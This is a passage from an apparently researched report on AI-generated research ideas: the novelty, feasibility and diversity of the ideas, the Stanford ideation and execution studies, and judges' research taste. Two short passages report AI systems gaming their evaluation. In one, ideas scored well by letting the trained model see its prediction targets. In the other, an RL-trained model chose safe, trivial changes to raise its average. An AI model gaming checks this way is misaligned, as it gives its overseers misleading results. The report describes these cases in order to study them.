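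Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the pattern was already in that unpublished work. "It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*, says that Mestre's team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had also given Claude unpublished material while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre first worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material, but later told CNN that there was no way to show this and made no accusation of deliberate taking. Mestre said it was more likely that the search had relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies.

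Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Yoon and colleagues, Claude ran the initial search without human intervention, and they then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. They also say that the session records show Claude spotting the repeats by reading the DNA itself.

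Mestre and Anthropic could both be right: Mestre may have found the pattern first, and Claude may have found it independently. If the repeats are obvious to anyone who looks at the sequence, two groups could easily find them separately, though that also makes the finding less impressive. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that "many of us know about these systems", but he did not make clear whether that included the repeats. Judging by the public evidence, the pattern had not been published, but someone had probably already noticed it. Only Anthropic can inspect the training records needed to tell whether it was new to Claude.

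Some biologists had a different complaint. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, cites a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does. In this report's terms, the pattern is an observation, which becomes a research idea once someone conjectures what the repeats are for and proposes a test.

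### The argument that models only recombine

Penadés's remark about published "bits" suggests a more general argument against machine novelty. Because a language model learns from existing text, whatever it proposes must consist of pieces of that text. Rearranging old pieces does not make a new idea, so a language model cannot have one.

The premise that models learn only from existing text fits a bare model better than an agent, which can run code, read measurements and examine data that nobody has written about. Claude's search began with DNA sequences, so it could notice the repeats without a description of them in its training text. This example would be much weaker evidence if Mestre's suspicion were correct.

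The next step, that proposals must consist of old pieces, depends on what counts as a piece. If the pieces are words, the claim is true but doesn't show that the proposals lack novelty, because Einstein's papers also consist of existing words. If the pieces are whole methods and hypotheses, the claim would count against novelty, but it does not follow from how models learn. A model that has learned words and ways of combining them can write a hypothesis that appears nowhere in its training text. Gupta and Pruthi's results show that models sometimes reproduce whole methods, but not that every proposal must do so.

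Rearranging known ideas can produce a new one. Swanson's idea was new because no one had published the connection between its two halves, though both were already in print. Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, such as the comparison of an atom to the solar system, as one of three forms of creativity. Human science also appears to depend heavily on combination. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues compared how often pairs of journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random. Papers that mixed mostly conventional pairings with a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited. Citations are a rough measure of worth, and journals a rough stand-in for ideas, but the finding makes it hard to dismiss an idea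 merely because its parts are old.

Boden's other forms of creativity are exploring an established way of thinking and transforming it so that people can think what they previously could not. One could still argue, more narrowly, that models combine and explore but do not transform. The phage hypothesis and the enzyme system do not settle this, since both fit comfortably within existing biology. But Boden did not regard transformation as beyond computers. Programs that altered their own rules already existed, and the hard part was stating human values clearly enough for a program to judge the results.

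Combination has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The 2.77 million records in IdeaScientist's store can form about 3.8 trillion pairs. Most of these pairs have probably never appeared together in a paper, so a program could produce new combinations indefinitely by drawing pairs at random, but almost all would be worthless. Swanson's achievement was to pick out one pair worth a clinical trial.

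## Whether ideas that look good on paper hold up when tried

Swanson could not tell from novelty alone whether fish oil would help patients. An idea also needs promise, meaning the success researchers should expect if they pursue it. Promise depends partly on feasibility, which is whether they can carry out the idea with the time, skill and equipment they have. It also depends on effectiveness, which is whether the idea then does what its proposer hoped. In machine learning, that usually means beating existing methods.

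An idea's chance of success is *f* × *e*, where *f* is the chance that a team can complete the work and *e* is the chance that the completed method works. An idea with *f* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.8 has the same 16% chance as one with *f* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.2. More money or computers might help a team complete the first idea, but would do little for the second, which probably doesn't work.

The best evidence on whether AI-generated ideas are as good in practice as they look on paper comes from two linked experiments at Stanford. Experts first rated ideas from people and from the Stanford agent, and other researchers later carried out some of them.

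### Experts rate the ideas before anyone tries them

In 2024, Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), mostly PhD students, who had published 12 papers on average. Each had ten days to propose a new way of prompting language models, for $300 and a chance at a $1,000 bonus. They chose from seven topics, such as factuality, coding and social bias. For each proposal, the agent wrote one on the same topic, so that reviewers' preferences for certain topics wouldn't favor either side.

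All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model then rewrote them in one style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the human and AI proposals apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. The proposals may still have differed in detail, since the human ones averaged 902 words and the AI ones 1,186.

Without knowing the sources, 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews of three sets of 49 ideas: the human ideas, the agent's top-ranked ideas, and ideas that Si picked by hand from the agent's output. These are the average scores, from 1 to 10:

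| | Human ideas | AI ideas ranked by the agent | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Each idea had several reviewers and most reviewers rated several ideas, so the scores are not independent. Si and colleagues therefore analysed them in three ways, counting each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant in all three analyses, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a lead that large. The ideas that the agent itself ranked highest also led in excitement, and that lead was significant in two.

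The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the difference was not significant in any analysis. The study was too small to detect a modest difference, so this result does not show that the two groups of ideas were equally feasible.

Reviewers also gave feasibility almost no weight. Overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. An idea could therefore score well overall even if few people were able to carry it out.

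In written comments, reviewers complained that AI proposals left out implementation details and comparisons with strong existing methods, and chose unsuitable datasets. One proposal required further training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, which would take a great many GPUs (the processors used to train such models). Reviewers found the human ideas more practical and closer to existing work, but sometimes less innovative.

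The comparison was also uneven. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that the agent generated many ideas and selected among them, while each person contributed one. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average the writers ranked their submissions in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. So the agent's selected ideas competed with fairly ordinary human ones. The comparison reasonably tests what each source can supply on request, but not whether AI can match researchers' best ideas.

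### Forty-three researchers carry the ideas out

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one of these ideas. The researchers named their preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without being told whether a person or the agent had written it. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

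Another 58 reviewers then rated the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. They judged the two groups of projects almost equally faithful to the original proposals, at 6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas, and gave both groups' code an average of 3.58 out of 5. Poor workmanship on one side is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The table compares the scores of the same 43 ideas before and after execution:

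| | Human, before | Human, after | Change | AI, before | AI, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

An idea's ideation-execution gap is the drop in its rating between the proposal and the finished project. The drop was larger for AI ideas than for human ideas on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant.

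Human ideas had higher final scores on every measure, but none of these leads is statistically significant when each idea counts once. The leads in excitement, effectiveness and overall score become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but this overstates the evidence because each project received four or five reviews. The experiment shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

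Neither group did well by the standards of the field. On the overall scale, a 3 means a clear rejection at a major AI conference, and a 4 means "Ok but not good enough". Individual scores varied widely around the averages, though. Among eight projects that Si and colleagues picked at random as examples, the best human idea scored 5.3, the best AI idea 5.0, and the worst AI idea 2.3.

Chance in which ideas were selected may account for part of the gap. The 24 AI ideas had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, above the average of about 5.5 for AI ideas in the 2024 study, while the human ideas had scored 4.83, below their average of 5.10. Because ratings are noisy, a group that happens to score high once will tend to score lower the next time, a pattern known as regression to the mean. Measured from the averages for the whole 2024 study, effectiveness scores fall by about 1.4 points for the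 AI ideas and 0.3 for the human ideas. The AI scores still fall far more, but the difference between the falls shrinks from 1.8 points to about 1.1.

### What the first reviewers had missed

Scores before execution barely predicted scores afterwards. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended to become less exciting papers. These figures are imprecise. With only 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.3. Early ratings may predict the outcome to some extent, but probably not strongly.

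Other evidence suggests that novelty in particular is a poor guide to how well an idea works. In Zhang and colleagues' MLRC-Bench test, AI agents proposed and implemented methods for seven machine-learning research competitions. The correlation between the methods' novelty ratings and their measured performance was −0.06.

Si and colleagues explain the gap mainly by what reviewers could consider at each stage. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements, without considering that they might not. Once there were results, almost all reviewers took them into account. One gave a low score to an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did not clearly improve on a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers of finished projects also noticed missing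 comparisons, unusual measures of success and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked.

Some AI proposals also included plans that weren't feasible. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" excited reviewers partly because it planned to have native speakers rate the outputs. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of manual evaluation. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way. This explains little of the gap, since the other 18 AI ideas still fell by 2.01 points overall.

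The fall in novelty scores is odd because running an experiment doesn't change how much a method differs from earlier work. Reviewers may have recognised similar papers more easily once they saw the full method. That would fit Gupta and Pruthi's finding that one of the agent's showcased proposals had renamed the parts of a published method. Reviewers may also have lowered every score because the results were disappointing. Ideas whose overall score fell more also tended to lose more on novelty (correlation 0.81), which either explanation could produce.

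### How far the result reaches

All 43 projects were about prompting, which Si and colleagues chose because it is quick and needs little equipment. They caution that the results may not extend to research that needs large-scale data collection or training, or to fields outside AI. Reviewers might predict outcomes better in fields with well-tested theory, and worse in fields where experiments often surprise people.

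Dropouts are another concern, since 66 people started and 43 finished. One project ended because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent parts of the method. Si and colleagues excluded it, so the results omit a clear case of an infeasible idea. The others who left gave personal reasons, but people may be quicker to leave for such reasons once they have lost faith in an idea. The finished projects may therefore be better than a fair sample of the ideas would have been. It is hard to say which side this would favour.

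The rule against changing the method was necessary, because otherwise the experiment would have tested the executors' ideas as well, but it also meant that only the first version of each idea was tested. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) traced eight machine-learning and NLP projects and found that, in each one, a particular result or paper led the researchers to change one part of the idea. One team wanted to generate text from tables using only a few hundred examples. Their first network could either compose words or copy them from the table. In experiments, it learned to copy from very few examples but did not learn to compose, so they replaced the composing half with a language model already trained on other text, a change that the Stanford participants would not have been allowed to make.

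Nobody knows whether such revisions would have helped the AI ideas more than the human ones. Rewriting the text is a poor substitute for running experiments, though it can still impress a judge. Li and Chen took 26 pairs, each with an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge who read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs.

### Feeding results back into ideation

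If judges cannot tell from a proposal what will work, an ideation agent could learn from experiments instead. Si and colleagues tried to automate the execution of research ideas in 2024, but their software often skipped or altered steps, so its results were misleading. By January 2026 they had a system that could run hundreds of ideas, described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

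A language model writes a batch of ideas in English. For each idea, a model writes ten versions of the changes it requires in a working program, and tries up to twice to correct any that don't fit. The software runs the first version that fits and records its score. When the model writes the next batch, its instructions include earlier ideas and their scores. Half of the new ideas combine and vary the ones that beat the starting program, and the other half are meant to differ from earlier ideas. The share of variations grows in later rounds.

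The team tried this on two problems. The first was to improve a method for training a small language model to solve mathematics problems within a fixed time. The original method reached 48.0% accuracy and the best one the search found reached 69.4%, about the same as the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford class. The second was to train a small language model to a set level of prediction error as quickly as possible. The search cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, still far slower than the public record of about 2.1 minutes, which was set by people.

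In a comparison on the speed problem, GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, found better ideas when the search gave it feedback from test results than when it wrote the same number of ideas without seeing any results. The typical idea still didn't help. On the mathematics problem, ideas that changed the training algorithm averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on the model that wrote them, which is worse than making no change. The system succeeded by testing hundreds of ideas and building on the few that worked.

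The winning scores also need some caution. The team chose the 69.4% method using the same problems on which they reported its accuracy, so part of its lead may be luck. They did not test whether the methods also work on larger models or other data. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while the other two models they tried soon levelled off. During development, some ideas got good scores by changing the program so that the trained model could see the words it was supposed to predict, until the team blocked this.

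Si and colleagues also used the scores to train a model through reinforcement learning. On the mathematics problem, the average score of its ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best score showed no clear improvement. The model seems to have learned more about which ideas would run than about which would work well. Ideas that failed to run scored zero, so it could raise its average by proposing simple changes that were almost sure to run. On the speed problem, two such changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 at the end.

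### No repeat with 2026 models

The AI ideas in both Stanford experiments came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models in which researchers carry out randomly assigned human and AI ideas, and reviewers rate the ideas before and after. The size of the gap for current models is therefore unknown.

AI-generated projects can sometimes satisfy reviewers once carried out. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), one of three AI-generated papers submitted to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference received scores good enough for acceptance. But three papers, with no matched human papers, provide little evidence about how AI and human ideas compare.

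The study closest to a repeat is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). They asked 28 AI safety researchers for training methods that would reduce problems such as deception in small language models. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30, covering seven problems. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same problems, and the team trained models with both the human and the AI methods. On each of the seven problems, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

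However, the agents, unlike the people, could revise their methods after seeing results. The AI figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Their results do show that untested human ideas often fail too. On three of the seven problems, no human idea improved results on every safety test used for scoring without significantly harming the model's general abilities.

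*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected only ratings. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 research papers published in 2026, without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 50 for expected success and the papers 71. The gap was smaller for feasibility, at 64 and 75, and smaller still for presentation, at 58 and 63. The scores for expected success reverse the 2024 Stanford result, in which reviewers expected AI ideas to be at least as effective as human ones.

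Several things could explain the reversal without the ideas having become worse. The human papers reported methods that their authors had already tested, while nobody carried out the AI proposals. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and none was among the strongest available. Reviewers labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews and may have marked them down for that. Proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored above the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but below them on feasibility and expected success.

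*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, propose small experiments based on seven recent NLP papers. Another model then carried out each experiment with up to 45 minutes of GPU time. Of the 415 proposals, 412 produced a result, so feasibility was hardly an obstacle at this scale. AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those went beyond the original paper and were not obvious.

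Before each experiment, the model that proposed it set a threshold that the result should pass and estimated the chance that it would. About 37% of the results passed. That figure is not a success rate, because some models set stricter thresholds than others, and half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave useful evidence about the hypothesis. The models' forecasts were more accurate than a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers had passed, with an average squared error of 0.192 against 0.240. Current models can therefore partly predict the results of small, precisely specified experiments.

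Kanke had no human proposals for comparison, and language models made all the quality judgements. But proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 when a model worked alone, whereas the Stanford participants were paid $20 an hour and spent about 100 hours on each idea. If the Stanford comparison were repeated with ideas that need only a small computing experiment, executing them would now cost much less, and most of the money would go to human ideas and expert reviewers.

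## How varied AI-generated ideas are

Diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another. The experiments so far mostly scored ideas one at a time, so they could not detect a system that keeps proposing the same idea.

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI for five ways to relieve Raynaud's and gets five fish-oil trials that differ only in dose. A reviewer who saw only one of them might give it 8 out of 10, but if fish oil doesn't work, all five will fail. Another set might contain one fish-oil trial, a drug that relaxes the artery walls, heated gloves, a course in hand-warming exercises and a change in working hours. These ideas might average only 6, but the failure of one would be little evidence that the others would fail. Many laboratories would prefer the second set, although how much variety helps them find a better idea also depends on how well they can recognize the best one.

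### Ways to measure variety

The simplest measure of variety is the share of ideas that are not duplicates, which requires a rule for when two ideas count as the same. Another measure is the average distance between pairs of ideas, usually computed from their embeddings.

A different approach is to sort the ideas into categories and see how evenly they spread. If a share *p*<sub>c</sub> of the ideas falls in category *c*, and there are *k* categories, the normalized entropy is

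*H* = −(Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> log *p*<sub>c</sub>) / log *k*

*H* is 0 when every idea is in one category and 1 when all categories have equal shares. Raising *k* to the power *H* gives the "effective number" of categories, which is easier to picture. Ten ideas split evenly between two categories have an effective number of 2. If nine are in one category and one is in the other, the effective number is about 1.4.

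These measures can give different results. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings of the answers spread over far more dimensions, 120 instead of 44 by one measure. But when a language model sorted the answers by their core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, though the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. More varied vocabulary and sentence structure could account for some of the wider spread in embeddings.

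### Two hundred ideas out of four thousand

In the best-known example of repetition, the Stanford agent generated 4,000 seed ideas on each topic, but only about 200, or 5%, remained after its software removed duplicates. Si and colleagues also found that each batch contained a smaller share of new ideas than the one before, even though the agent was instructed not to repeat earlier ideas. The running total of new ideas eventually levelled off, so another 4,000 seed ideas would probably have added very little.

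The 5% depends heavily on the agent's similarity threshold of 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the same threshold on answers to everyday requests, such as one for a metaphor involving time, where one answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Pairs that expressed different ideas still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how they sorted the ideas. They used a different embedding model and did not study research proposals, so these rates don't apply to the Stanford agent. But the agent's ideas on a topic also share a subject and a format, which raises their similarity even when they propose different things.

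Mistaken matches also accumulate, because the software compares each idea with all earlier ones. If it wrongly matched 1% of different pairs, and the errors were independent, a new idea compared with 200 others would have only a 13% chance (0.99<sup>200</sup>) of being kept. The filter could therefore explain some of the levelling off. The researchers checked sample pairs, which guards against this to some extent, but nobody has put 4,000 human ideas on one topic through the same filter. The agent clearly repeated itself a great deal, but 5% is a rough figure for one 2024 model and one filter.

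### Nine models and 11,683 papers

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares models' ideas with human ones, which the duplicate count does not do. The study used 5,994 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and 5,689 from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified the earlier papers, usually about six, that had probably led to it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed one new idea each, so they started from roughly the same literature as the human authors.

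Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, classified every idea in two ways. It first labelled the opportunity, meaning why the work is needed:

- a contradiction or puzzle
- a missing explanation
- assumptions that are too narrow
- missing evidence or measurements
- separate lines of work that someone could connect (a "bridge")
- a risk of failure
- a shortage of money, data or time

It then labelled the method, meaning how the work responds:

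- synthesis of existing approaches
- extension to broader conditions
- making something more robust
- formal derivation
- systematic measurement
- building a tool or system
- optimization or search

On 150 papers, its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers.

People framed 12.1% of their ideas as bridges, and the models between 47.1% and 64.2%. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. This table gives the human figures and those of five of the models, with the shares split between machine learning (ML) and *Nature Communications* (NC):

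| | Bridge, ML | Bridge, NC | Synthesis, ML | Synthesis, NC | Entropy, opportunity | Entropy, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 14.0% | 10.2% | 6.6% | 3.4% | 0.926 | 0.920 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 35.2% | 35.5% | 11.4% | 0.737 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 13.2% | 0.758 | 0.874 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.5% | 38.1% | 46.5% | 11.1% | 0.642 | 0.828 |
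| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.9% | 54.2% | 37.8% | 19.5% | 0.568 | 0.814 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.3% | 45.2% | 51.1% | 11.3% | 0.550 | 0.735 |

The effective number of kinds of opportunity used, out of seven, was about 6.1 for people and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the nine models. For methods, it was 6.0 for people and between 4.1 and 5.5 for the models.

A bridge can be an excellent idea, as Swanson's was. The models' individual ideas could also be specific. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals as slightly more specific and less generic than the human ones. But Claude's set of proposals was still much narrower than the human set, as in the fish-oil example.

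Chen and colleagues looked more closely at two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When they reduced each idea to one sentence, the main verb was "integrate" in 34% of the models' ideas and 2% of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely as the models to "replace" something, such as a weak component of an existing method. Using a second model did not add much variety, because the two models' ideas for the same paper were more similar to each other than to the human idea.

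The set-up may encourage bridges, because the models had to base each idea on six papers alone, which invites combining them, and the instructions asked them to "synthesize" the research gap. Chen and colleagues tried more neutral wording, which cut Qwen3-8B's bridges by about a tenth and slightly increased DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. The models produced more bridges when they received summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. They also produced more when they could reason at length before answering, which raised Qwen3-8B's share from 50% to 71%. In every variation, though, the models received only a small set of papers, whereas the human authors could also draw on failed experiments, colleagues and other reading.

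The comparison also pits thousands of research teams against one model at a time. A single researcher who had to produce 11,683 ideas would also favour certain approaches. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is less versatile than a person, but better evidence about what would happen if thousands of teams replaced their own ideas with those of the same few models.

A larger study with a different measure found a smaller gap. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 12 fields with five kinds of agent, including one modelled on Co-Scientist. The average distance between ideas in the same research area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out. Mathematics was the only field without this gap. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas addressed a question that was absent from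 the five papers the agent started with, while 90.4% introduced a new method. Average distance is a weak indicator of whether ideas share a template, since two proposals to "integrate" different things can be far apart. This may be why the gap looks so much smaller than the one in Chen and colleagues' categories.

### Searching where researchers are unlikely to look

If models tend to produce familiar combinations of ideas, a designer could select the combinations another way. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Alien Space of Science*, using 16,068 papers about language models. They had a language model break each paper into short statements of its techniques, then grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". The average paper contains about three atoms.

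The team trained two small models on these atoms. A coherence model learned which atoms appear together in papers, and it gives high scores to combinations that resemble a real paper. An availability model learned which atoms tend to occur in the same author's work. It scores a combination by comparing it with the past work of 39,791 authors and taking the median similarity among the closest authors, so that one person who publishes very widely cannot make a combination look available.

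The software then scored all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms by

*F* = (1 − *β*) × coherence + *β* × unavailability

with both scores standardized and *β* set to 0.7. It kept the top 300, and Claude Opus 4.7 turned each into a short proposal. For comparison, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose their own sets of three from the same list of atoms, and another 300 sets came from random draws. Claude wrote up all of these as well.

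Artiles and colleagues measured diversity with the Vendi score, which gives an effective number of distinct ideas based on how many atoms the ideas share. Their method scored 225 out of a possible 300. Claude scored 56.5 when it chose each set of atoms in a separate request, but 198 when it chose all 300 sets in one request and could see its earlier choices. A user could therefore get most of the improvement by asking for the whole list at once. Randomly chosen sets scored highest, at 250, so diversity is easy to achieve and has little value on its own.

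Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated one idea from each source without knowing where it came from. The "alien" ideas and Claude's tied on overall quality at 4.03, ahead of the random sets at 3.75 and Gemini's at 3.68. The alien ideas scored highest for novelty and feasibility, and Claude's for coherence and promise. With ten ideas per source, these differences are too small to rank the methods. Random combinations scored nearly as well as the others, which suggests that a good writer can make almost any three techniques sound like a project.

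An AI judge that compared larger samples ranked the alien ideas first. They won 55.6% of their matches, while Gemini's won 54.4%. But the judge was told to prefer coherent ideas that the research community would be unlikely to reach, which is what the method optimizes for.

The team also ran ten ideas from each source through an automated system that revised the idea, carried out small experiments and wrote a report. Two of Claude's ten original ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, compared with eight of its ten final reports. Gemini's count rose from four to five, and the count for the alien ideas stayed at zero. Ten ideas per source are too few to measure this drift precisely, but varied proposals can clearly become less varied later if a model keeps revising the work towards a popular theme.

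The long-run value of the alien ideas is harder to test. Artiles and colleagues rebuilt their models from papers published before 2025 and checked which of 1.14 million combinations appeared in 2025 papers. When they ranked the combinations by coherence alone, the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 that appeared, against 21 expected by chance. Giving some weight to unavailability helped to find combinations that no earlier paper had contained. With *β* at 0.4, the top 10,000 included 40 of these, against 12 expected by chance. With *β* at 0.9, it included none of the 2025 combinations. The test is limited because a combination that researchers publish within a year was evidently available to someone. Evidence that a truly unavailable idea is good would take much longer to arrive.

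The availability score also doesn't distinguish combinations people have overlooked from ones they tried and abandoned, since failed attempts are rarely published. Two of the researchers co-founded Tiptree Systems, which funded the work and develops commercial research-discovery tools.

### AI tools and the range of topics in science

Published science also provides evidence about variety, though it concerns AI tools in general rather than ideation. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. Most of these used older techniques for finding patterns in data, such as programs that classify images. Large language models appear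 only in the last few years of the data, and the results for that period are preliminary.

Hao and colleagues found that papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics than other papers, even though scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. They placed papers in an embedding space, took batches of AI papers and of other papers, and measured how far the most distant paper in each batch lay from the centre. This distance was typically 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and the gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. AI papers were also less evenly spread, as measured by entropy. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) likewise finds that AI-based work from 2004 to 2024 concentrated on fewer topics than other research.

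The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, though people often describe it as a shrinkage of science. If AI papers are added to the research that would have been done anyway, science covers no less ground than before. It narrows only if researchers give up other topics to use AI, and the comparison does not measure how many did. Hao and colleagues also say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

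*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to score higher on both novelty and citations. Even if each paper is unusual, many of them may still cover the same few areas.

### Is narrowing a harm?

The best defence of the narrowing is that scientists should work on questions they can answer. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful, and had almost no relation to a topic's earlier impact or funding priority. People tend to use a new instrument on the problems it suits, and a 4.63% narrower range may be acceptable if AI makes researchers much more productive. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work can help with replication and produce solid solutions to central problems.

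They worry, however, that science will settle for the best explanation within a well-studied area and miss better ones elsewhere. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for instance, often have little data. Individual scientists earn citations and promotions for working in popular areas, so they have little reason to go elsewhere. James Evans, a co-author of the paper, called this a "public goods problem" in a report carried by the radio station WKMS (2026).

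The evidence of wasted effort is weaker. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite each other 22% less often than papers that share a non-AI source, which could mean that more teams duplicate each other's work without knowing it. Hao and colleagues also report that the closest pairs of papers that don't cite each other are far more alike than the closest pairs that do. But their sample had about ten times as many non-citing pairs, so the closest of these would tend to be more alike anyway. Papers that cite a given AI paper also cover a 3.46% wider range of topics than those that cite a non-AI paper, which is hard to explain as simple stagnation.

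This evidence doesn't show whether the concentration around data-rich topics is sensible or harmful. Citation counts aren't enough to tell, because a crowded topic has more people to cite each paper. We would need to know whether readers learn less from another paper on a crowded topic than from one on a neglected topic, and Hao and colleagues did not measure that.

This defence is weaker for the ideas that language models propose. A biologist who chooses a data-rich question is more likely to answer it. Nobody has shown that "integrate these two methods" is easier to carry out or more likely to succeed than "replace this faulty component", so the same defence doesn't support the models' preference for integration. That preference might also fade as models improve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI steers scientists towards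 incremental work and highly capable AI steers them towards novel work. Measurements so far show little sign of this change. The ideas from GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five language models that Tang and Yang tested, were the least spread out.

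## How well experts and AI judges can rate an untested idea

A varied set of ideas is of little use to a laboratory that cannot pick out the good ones. Research taste is the ability to tell which untested ideas will be worth the work. People usually think it comes from long experience, but an AI judge might have it too.

A judge's ratings are unreliable if other judges, or the same judge on another day, would rate the same ideas differently. Even reliable ratings lack validity if they don't predict how the ideas perform when tested.

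If five reviewers compare ten pairs of proposals and all five always prefer the proposal with more mathematics, they will agree on every pair, so their reliability will be perfect. But if the amount of mathematics has nothing to do with which method works, they will be right about only five pairs on average. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two AI methods would perform better, and mathematically complex but ineffective methods often misled them.

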